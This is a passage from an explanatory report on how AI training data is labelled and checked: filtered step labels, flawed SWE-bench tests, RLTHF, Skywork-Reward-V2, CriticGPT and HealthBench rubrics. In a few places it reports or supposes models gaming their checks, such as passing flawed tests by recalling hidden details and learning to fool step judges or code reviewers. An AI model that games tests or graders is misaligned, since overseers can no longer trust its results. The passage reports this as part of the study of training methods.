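The team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the completion labels and the AI labels put the first error at the same step or both showed no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A model trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as good as one trained on all the AI labels.

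Agreement is more informative here than for preference pairs, because there are more ways to be wrong. A ten-step solution has eleven possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error". Suppose each method is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the other's and spread evenly over the ten remaining labels. Both are right on 36% of solutions and agree on the same wrong label on only 1.6%, so about 96% of the labels that the filter keeps are right. Real mistakes coincide more often than that, especially when both methods overlook an error. The filter also tends to drop difficult solutions, because the methods are most likely to differ on them.

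The filter doesn't make labelling cheaper, since every solution needs both kinds of label before the team can discard any. It reduces the cost of training instead, and a developer can replace the discarded solutions by generating more. The filter kept 1.5 million of the team's 3 million solutions. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, though no better before it. A valid step that the completer can finish three times in eight gets a soft label of 0.375, which trains the reward model to treat the step as probably wrong.

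Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points higher than the one trained on PRM800K. Automatic labels therefore outperformed PRM800K's human labels, though the automatically labelled dataset was several times larger.

Reasoning models were already better still. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when simply asked to find the first error, while the Qwen model that had served as the AI labeller scored 61.2. In 2023, Lightman had said that models would often label an obvious mathematical mistake as correct. A developer repeating Qwen's experiment today could use a far stronger labeller, and human labels might no longer give the best results.

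### Tests in place of labellers

For code, tests can replace the answer key by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) applied completion-based scoring to short programming problems as well as mathematics. A step in a program can be a single line, and its score is the share of completed programs that pass the tests. More often, developers skip step labels and reward a model directly when its program passes.

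Tests can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects, each with tests that a correct change should pass. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping the sound ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

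| Problem found | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| Tests demanded details that the task didn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests checked features that the task didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, but the task never mentioned that name, so a solution that used any other name failed immediately. In another, the tests covered all three bugs that the original change had fixed, but the task described only one.

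OpenAI audited problems that its model found hard, which would naturally include many with unfair tests, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty even though three engineers had approved each one.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Project maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. But they were judging particular failed attempts, many of which were probably just wrong, whereas OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a valid change. The sample of 27 problems is also small.

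If a developer trains a model on unfair tests and every attempt fails, the model learns little from the problem and the computation is wasted. If some attempts happen to match the hidden details, training rewards guessing or memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter even though the task didn't.

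Tests that check too little are worse for training because they systematically reward incomplete work. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that an incomplete fix could pass. AI agents reviewing the same tasks put the figure at 4.1%, so people were still finding gaps that the agents missed or classified differently.

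### What people still have to check

By 2026, a developer with a reliable answer key or a good set of tests has little reason to pay people to label individual answers as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also drops the reward model and scores each attempt directly against the key or tests. People work at an earlier stage instead, writing the problems and making sure the keys and tests are sound. An expert can verify an answer key once, and a model can then attempt the problem thousands of times, but an error in the key affects every attempt. Lightman estimated that about 6% of GSM8K's problems had mistakes in their answers.

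Proofs have no final number to compare with a known answer. People can label their steps instead, but Lightman expected it to be hard and expensive to find enough people to check olympiad-level work. A formal proof checker such as Lean removes the need for these labellers. The model writes its proof in a language with exact rules, and a program confirms that every step follows from what came before. The checker rejects a proof that reaches a correct conclusion through faulty steps, and it accepts any valid step, however unusual.

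Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If it includes the assumption that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a worthless proof. Proof checkers also can't read ordinary language, so most solutions that chatbots write for users would have to be translated first.

Formal tools can help there indirectly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that uses them, instead of people, to train models that judge individual steps. The paper warns that such a model still only predicts whether a step is right, so a system in training could learn to fool it. The paper's own method splits a task into operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks that each step respects them. This check is harder to fool but proves less. It can confirm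 that a step produced a list of dates, for example, but not that the dates are right.

None of these checks tests whether an answer is clear or its approach sensible. PRM800K's labellers had to separate steps that made progress from steps that were merely correct. A proof checker accepts a valid proof however many unnecessary steps it contains, so a proof that passes may be no use to a student.

For code, the gap is large. In the maintainers' study, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Many of the objections concerned style or the project's conventions, but some changes had bugs that the tests missed: they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models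 dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

Maintainers' verdicts are noisy. The same reviewers approved only 68% of the human-written changes they saw, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Labels for maintainability would therefore show the same disagreement as other preference data.

Benchmark makers have started to measure these qualities directly. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric that covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour.

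## People correct the labels AI gets wrong: RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2

Tests can't show which of two working programs a maintainer would prefer, so many technical pairs still need a labeller's judgement. An AI labeller is cheap but makes mistakes. One compromise is to have a model label everything and pay people to correct only the labels it got wrong. It is hard to find those labels without already knowing the right ones.

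*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two ways of combining human and AI labels. Either people and models both label every item and a rule merges the results, or a procedure decides whether a person or a model labels each item. The second way saves more human work, but only if the procedure sends people the items the AI is likely to get wrong. Banerjee's mixtures divided the budget without considering where the AI was likely to be wrong, and they did no better than the better of the two sources alone.

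### How RLTHF finds doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a procedure for choosing preference pairs. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. Microsoft had in mind companies that adapt a model to a customer's data, where sometimes only the customer's own experts may read all of it. The procedure has six steps:

1. An AI labeller compares every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
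2. The developer trains a reward model on the AI labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.
4. The developer ranks the pairs by gap, and people relabel some of those with low or negative gaps.
5. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with large gaps. It leaves out the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked.
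6. The developer trains a new reward model on this set, ranks the pairs again and repeats the process.

The ranking works because a reward model mostly learns the patterns that many labels share. Suppose the AI labeller usually prefers accurate summaries but occasionally picks an inaccurate one. The reward model will still tend to score the accurate summary higher, so the mistaken label gets a negative gap.

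RLTHF sets its boundaries at two sharp bends in the curve of ranked gaps. The reliable labels end at one bend, and the unreliable labels start at the other. If the reliable labels end at a gap of +2, a label with a gap below −2 disagrees with the reward model about as strongly as a reliable label agrees with it. RLTHF reverses such labels automatically, and people start relabelling at −2.

The procedure runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of those pairs in each round. Each round therefore uses 1% of the full dataset, or about 1,600 labels for HH-RLHF, and six rounds use 6%. The last reward model then relabels the entire dataset. At the earlier estimate of $26.25 per pair for three specialists, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF would cost about $250,000, compared with $4.2 million for all of it.

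People relabel 6% of all pairs, but 24% of the pairs in the quarter of the data where they work. GPT-4o mislabelled roughly 25% of test pairs, so people relabelled almost as many pairs in that quarter as GPT-4o had probably got wrong. Most of the saving comes from applying the final reward model to the other three quarters.

### What the relabelling achieved

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, OpenAI's collection of labelled Reddit summaries. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% after six rounds. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after seven. Starting with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini made almost no difference once people had relabelled 10% of the data.

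The researchers then used DPO to train a small model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training, which produced these win rates:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, starting from GPT-4o | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

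On HH-RLHF, training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement, while RLTHF beat training on the full set of human labels by only 2.4 points. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone.

Choosing the right pairs was not enough to produce these gains. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini, Xu and colleagues switched off the fourfold repetition and the exclusion of doubtful pairs:

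| After five rounds | HH-RLHF accuracy | TL;DR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no repetition or exclusion | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Human labels on carefully chosen pairs therefore added almost nothing until they were repeated to give them more weight and the doubtful AI labels were removed. The comparison with random relabelling is less informative than it looks, because the paper describes no repetition or exclusion for the random version. A fairer test would treat both versions the same way and change only which pairs people label. It would also help to test about 9,700 human labels without any AI labels, which is another way to spend the same budget.

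Counting each human label four times worked better than counting it once or eight times. Too little repetition lets the AI labels outweigh the corrections, and too much makes the reward model overfit to a few pairs. Collecting the human labels in rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points over collecting them all at once. The researchers saw no clear benefit from many small rounds and suggest about two large ones, which is more practical when the labellers are busy specialists.

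### The "human" labels in the experiments

The main experiments in RLTHF used no new human labels. When the method called for a human label, the researchers took it from an altered version of the existing dataset. To make this version, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The altered labels were used both in place of new human corrections and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

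The 89.6% therefore measures how well a reward model reproduces labels that another reward model helped to create. These labels are unusually easy to learn, because the process has removed the ones that didn't fit a pattern. Human labels are much less consistent. Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, for example, agreed 63% of the time.

Xu and colleagues altered the labels because mistakes in the public data would otherwise have collected among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real labellers' mistakes would probably collect there too, and RLTHF would repeat each one four times. The researchers expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, which is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

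Training on the altered HH-RLHF labels instead of the originals raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. This 4.7-point gain is about twice RLTHF's lead over the altered human labels. A developer with a noisy human dataset might gain a good deal by cleaning it up automatically before paying for new labels.

The experiments also included no experts or technical content, although the method is meant to save experts' time. Technical pairs could be harder for RLTHF, because its ranking exposes labels that break the AI labeller's usual pattern. If that pattern is wrong, the ranking can flag correct labels instead of incorrect ones.

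Suppose 100 pairs each contain a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one, and the AI labeller chooses the polished answer in 70 of them. A reward model fitted to these labels scores polished answers higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores is therefore +0.85 for the 70 wrong labels and −0.85 for the 30 correct ones. RLTHF would send people the 30 correct labels, or reverse them automatically if −0.85 fell beyond its boundary.

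The method can recover by repeating the labels that specialists confirm. If they confirm the 30 correct labels and each counts four times, the next training set has 120 labels for correct answers and 70 for polished ones. The new reward model then scores correct answers higher by log(120/70), or about 0.54, so in the next round the 70 wrong labels are the ones with negative gaps. Fourfold repetition works as long as the AI labeller is wrong on fewer than 80% of such pairs.

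It works only if the people can recognise the correct answer. If they also choose the polished answer 70% of the time, their 30 labels split 21 to 9. Repeating those labels and adding the 70 AI labels gives the polished answers a lead of 154 to 36, which is worse than before anyone checked.

### How Skywork built its dataset

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger project that did involve new human labels. The AI company Skywork gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Models had written the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. About a third concerned code and 7.5% mathematics, so the project is closer to technical labelling than RLTHF's experiments were.

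Fewer than 20 trained labellers produced the gold labels over about nine months. For each pair of answers, language models had already written notes on the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. The labellers checked these notes and then chose the better answer. They had to check facts with a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could consult leading chatbots but remained responsible for the final choice.

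They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 over the project. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. If the five-minute labels cost $0.70, the rate for them was $8.40 an hour, far below the $35 that Schmidt and colleagues paid people with degrees.

Skywork used the gold labels to direct AI labelling, in eight rounds. In each round, a reward model trained on AI labels scored the gold pairs, which showed where it was weak. Skywork then searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the gold label, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

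k = 8, if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

For p = 0.7, this gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which rounds up to 3 similar pairs. A pair that the reward model orders correctly with 95% confidence brings in only one, and any pair it orders wrongly brings in eight.

Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Each received up to eight similar gold examples with their human labels, so it could follow the same standard. Each model labelled every pair more than once, and Skywork merged the labels within each model and then across models. Skywork then trained the next reward model on the resulting "silver" labels.

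People did no more labelling after the eight rounds. To filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs, Skywork trained another reward model on gold labels alone. Filtering favoured pairs whose original label agreed with this model and with either the main reward model or the AI labellers. Skywork needed the AI labellers only for pairs where the main reward model disagreed with the original label. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

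Skywork had people check a sample of these decisions. They agreed with 92% of the filter's reversals and 86% of the labels it kept. If the sample is representative, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels. Adding reversed pairs to the training data raised an experimental reward model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%. The best earlier open reward model had scored 73.8%.

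How the pairs were selected mattered much more than how many there were. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, while a model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat an earlier model almost nine times its size.

### How much the people contributed

Skywork repeated part of the first round with different kinds of filtering. Filtering by AI labellers alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI labellers similar gold examples added 0.9 points. The gap remained after eight rounds, when a version with no human guidance scored 74.2 and the normal process scored 79.0.

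These results look like strong support for human labels, but another test complicates them. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help:

| What the labellers could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and AI tools | +3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling may not be real. Nearly all of the benefit appeared when people had help, much of which came from language models.

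Skywork also measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people with AI tools. People without AI tools chose a different answer on 19% of objective pairs. Some of these differences are ordinary inconsistency between labellers, but some must be cases where using a tool changed the verdict. The table therefore favours methods that resemble the gold labelling process, and it doesn't show which method was most often right.

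In this project, a "human label" is a decision that a person took responsibility for after consulting search results and models. To save time, Skywork had models mark answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance, so labellers still read the answers but no longer had to question a chatbot about them. Beck's participants missed many errors when they saw an AI suggestion first, and Skywork's labellers could have done the same.

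Skywork's researchers, some of whom labelled data themselves, concluded that models were more reliable than their labellers on mathematics and code. The labellers weren't experts in every subject, and unless they paid for specialists, the researchers saw models with tools as the only practical option for the hardest pairs. On those pairs, people may have contributed mainly by choosing a tool, noticing when tools disagreed and discarding pairs that remained unclear.

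The people could search the web, have code run and consult reasoning models, while many of the AI labellers in the early rounds were ordinary chat models without those tools. The 2.3-point gain from human filtering over AI filtering may therefore come partly from better tools. Skywork couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models over the whole dataset, and it leaves open whether those models could replace the people. In a later test, the project's full group of AI labellers scored 87.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 80.0% for the project's reward model. An AI labeller with 2026 models and a code sandbox might close much of the gap with human filtering, at least for objective pairs.

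The paper includes a budget for developers who want to copy the method, assuming $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver one and $0.01 for a filtered pair. It suggests that $50,000 would buy 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and several million filtered pairs, but the gold and silver labels alone would cost that much. Cutting the silver labels to 200,000 would leave enough for 1.5 million filtered pairs. The price of gold labels also assumes cheap, quick work. At $8.75 for a single specialist's label, 50,000 would cost about $440,000.

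### Errors made with high confidence

In many systems, the model handles the cases where its confidence is high, and people review the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this approach on fact-checking AI-written answers. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone.

Training on AI labels may weaken this approach, because it can make the resulting model more confident in its mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained some on 3,800 labels from crowd workers and others on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, then tested all of them against the majority verdicts of several people.

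GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human ones, and produced better results with three of the four types of classifier. But the errors had a different distribution:

| Source of training labels | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

If people reviewed every comment on which the classifier was less than 90% confident, they would see 86–98% of the errors from a classifier trained on human labels, but only 61–79% of the errors from one trained on Qwen's labels. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made about as many errors in total as those trained on human labels, so a larger number of errors, not just a larger share, would probably escape review with GPT-5.2's labels.

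Training set size may also have affected the classifiers' confidence. The AI-labelled sets were more than six times as large, and a classifier often becomes more confident with more training data. Hakimi and colleagues compared confidence at these different sizes, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the label source. It also covered only one subjective task with crowd workers. The same pattern may well appear in reward models for code or medicine, but someone would have to measure it.

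One finding does suggest a problem with the labels themselves. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Comparing the two models' labels would have revealed little of this, because both erred in the same direction. A classifier that learns such a consistent mistake is unlikely to have low confidence when it repeats it.

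Hakimi and colleagues also tested active learning, in which the classifier picks the items that people should label next. They tried four methods, two of which favour the comments the classifier is least certain about. None of the four reliably beat random selection, with either human or AI labels. They suspect this was because a model had already removed irrelevant comments, which left less to gain from careful selection. In RLTHF, too, choosing pairs brought little benefit without repetition and exclusion. An uncertainty score by itself may therefore not greatly reduce the number of human labels developers need.

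The risk affects RLTHF and Skywork differently. RLTHF looks for labels that its reward model scores as uncertain or wrong, so an error that the AI labeller makes consistently can receive a large gap and pass as reliable. RLTHF also checks a few of the top-ranked labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. Skywork's rounds start from gold labels, so they can find pairs to which the reward model gives a confident but wrong score. When the reward model gives a gold pair a 2% chance of being right, Skywork brings in eight similar pairs, the same number as for a gold pair at 49%. This depends on the gold labels being correct, and the final filter again relies on agreement between models.

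Checking a random sample of the confident labels would help either method. If 1% of those labels are wrong, checking 160 gives an 80% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. Specialists should check the technical pairs.

### CriticGPT

A model can give people a specific fault to check instead of a confidence score. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a function should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check.

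To train it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used their ratings for RLHF. Critiques were easier to judge when the contractors knew where the bug was. They agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about which critique was better overall.

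The human reviewers came from the group that labelled ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. At $35 an hour, each review would cost about $29, more than three times the earlier estimate for one specialist's label.

CriticGPT found many more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of this gap to people writing shorter reviews, not knowing particular software libraries, and facing bugs that were hard to find. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT beat those working alone 60% of the time.

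CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who used it found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone but made fewer false claims, so they helped mainly by removing its mistakes. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

A developer can adjust how many problems the critic reports. OpenAI generated 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

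reward model's score + λ × number of problems listed

Suppose one critique lists two problems and scores 2.0, and another lists five and scores 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so the shorter critique is chosen. Raising λ to 0.3 changes the totals to 2.6 and 3.0, so the longer one is chosen instead. Critiques chosen with a higher λ catch more real bugs but give reviewers more false alarms to check. OpenAI didn't establish which balance produces the best training labels.

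Critiques can also reveal errors that a confidence score misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

OpenAI then applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second labeller gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and persuasive critiques may have swayed some reviewers. Still, it suggests that critiques could help choose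 which answers people recheck. Reviewers were more likely to find a real problem when they started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest.

In the experiment closest to labelling technical pairs, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help significantly. OpenAI had generated many solutions to find convincing failures but only one critique for each, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. Today's models would probably do much better, but a critic is of limited use when it can't solve the problem either.

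McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the improved labels. They assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. How the AI's help is presented may also matter. Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. CriticGPT's comments were already in the review form when contractors opened it, which is closer to the first, riskier design. But a reviewer can check a claim about a particular line of code more easily than a general verdict.

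OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to add models like CriticGPT to its labelling process. One of CriticGPT's developers later worked on an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They were concerned that models were producing more code than people could check thoroughly.

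This reviewer can read a project's whole codebase, whereas CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer worked much better with this access than with only the changed lines. OpenAI ran the reviewer on every code change its staff proposed, and over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. These reactions show that developers found the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

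Trębacz also warned that developers might rely on the reviewer too much and that models might learn to get around its checks. Another risk is that the same Codex model writes and reviews the code, and models tend to miss their own mistakes.

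## Experts write the criteria and AI applies them: HealthBench and rubric rewards

A reviewer using CriticGPT still examines answers one at a time, but reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people can read. Experts can instead write a rubric for each prompt before the model answers. The rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, usually with a weight for each criterion, and a language model checks every answer against it. Constitutional AI also relied on written instructions, but its principles had to suit any prompt, whereas a rubric can include details specific to one prompt, such as adrenaline for a question about a peanut allergy.

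### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for them, or roughly ten per conversation, according to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In one conversation, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. The user asks whether over-the-counter medicine will do. A simplified rubric, with invented weights, might look like this:

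| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services at once | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends an adrenaline injector if there is one | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that over-the-counter medicine is not enough | +5 | No | Yes |
| Suggests giving the friend food or drink | −6 | Yes | No |

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, score answers to HealthBench's questions with this formula:

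score = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

Answer A gets (10 + 7 − 6)/22 = 0.50 and answer B gets 22/22 = 1. An answer that explained the limits of medicine but also suggested a drink would get (5 − 6)/22, just below zero. The scoring software that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe in *Autorubric* would raise that score to 0. The physicians' real criteria are more demanding than these four. Two chatbots' answers to the peanut question scored only 0.21 and 0.34, although both told the user to call emergency services immediately.

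OpenAI had GPT-4.1 apply the criteria and compared its verdicts with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. Marking every criterion as met would have scored about 0.44. Physicians often disagreed, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%.

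Of the project's 262 physicians, 186 supplied the 60,896 verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had two verdicts. The 55–75% range must use a different measure, since it implies more disagreement. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could be due to chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36.

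Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so they weren't the cause. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

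Experts seem to agree more readily on whether a criterion is reasonable. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional questions in finance and law, experts wrote criteria with weights from −10 to +10. An independent expert reviewed each rubric, and the experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria, though approving someone else's list is easier than independently coming up with the same one.

### From a score to a reward

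OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but rubric scores can also serve as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, trained a small model called Qwen2.5-7B in four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. GPT-4o-mini checks each answer against the prompt's rubric.
3. The verdicts become a score between 0 and 1.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

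Rubrics as Rewards tests two ways to score an answer. The first adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the second, GPT-4o-mini reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, but makes it harder to see why an answer scored well.

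GRPO measures how far each score is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the answers receive +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. When the score is a weighted sum, a criterion that all or none of the answers meet adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on training. Experts' time is therefore best spent on criteria that the model in training meets only some of the time.

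Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing them on 1,000 others. Some of the models that wrote rubrics also received a reference answer, an example of a good answer.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
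| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues concluded that rubrics written by a model without expert input still fell short in high-stakes subjects, but the gap was not large. The 32.0% came from o3-mini's rubrics, whereas GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2% without reference answers, close to the physicians' result. In another of the paper's experiments, o3-mini's rubrics with reference answers scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so a difference of a point or so may mean little. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the final evaluation, so some of the gains could come from learning that grader's scoring patterns.

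Experts' criteria were much more useful here than experts' answers. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that the human-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly under its rubrics, which may explain why imitating them worked so badly. Doctors may find it easier to list everything an answer should cover than to write an answer that covers it all.

When a reference answer contains little information, an AI-written rubric can carry over an error from the question. One question in the paper's science dataset is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer gives only the correct choice, ethanol. The AI-written rubric awards 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining how immulcifiers work, whereas a chemist would probably have corrected the question first.

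### What an expert's time buys

Papers on rubrics rarely report how long experts spend writing them. On the Mercor project described earlier, writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric took hours. The comparison below assumes that an expert takes two hours to write a rubric and a second expert takes half an hour to review it, both paid $35 an hour as before.

| | Expert time | Cost | What it covers |
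|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair, three specialists | 45 minutes | $26.25 | Two answers |
| Rubric and review | 2.5 hours | $87.50 | Any number of answers to one prompt |

A rubric then costs as much as 3.3 pairs, but applying it costs very little. Rao and Callison-Burch used rubrics to train a small model on about 320 prompts, with 40 answers to each over the whole run. Gemini 3 Flash graded these 12,800 answers for about $12, or a tenth of a cent each. A specialist taking 7.5 minutes per answer would have needed 1,600 hours to grade them, whereas writing and reviewing 320 rubrics would take 800 hours.

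This comparison overstates the advantage of rubrics, because no developer would have people grade every answer. A reward model trained on preference pairs can also score answers to new prompts, but a rubric works only for the prompt it was written for. A developer who wants 20,000 training prompts therefore needs 20,000 rubrics, which would cost $1.75 million at $87.50 each.

### Automating the writing

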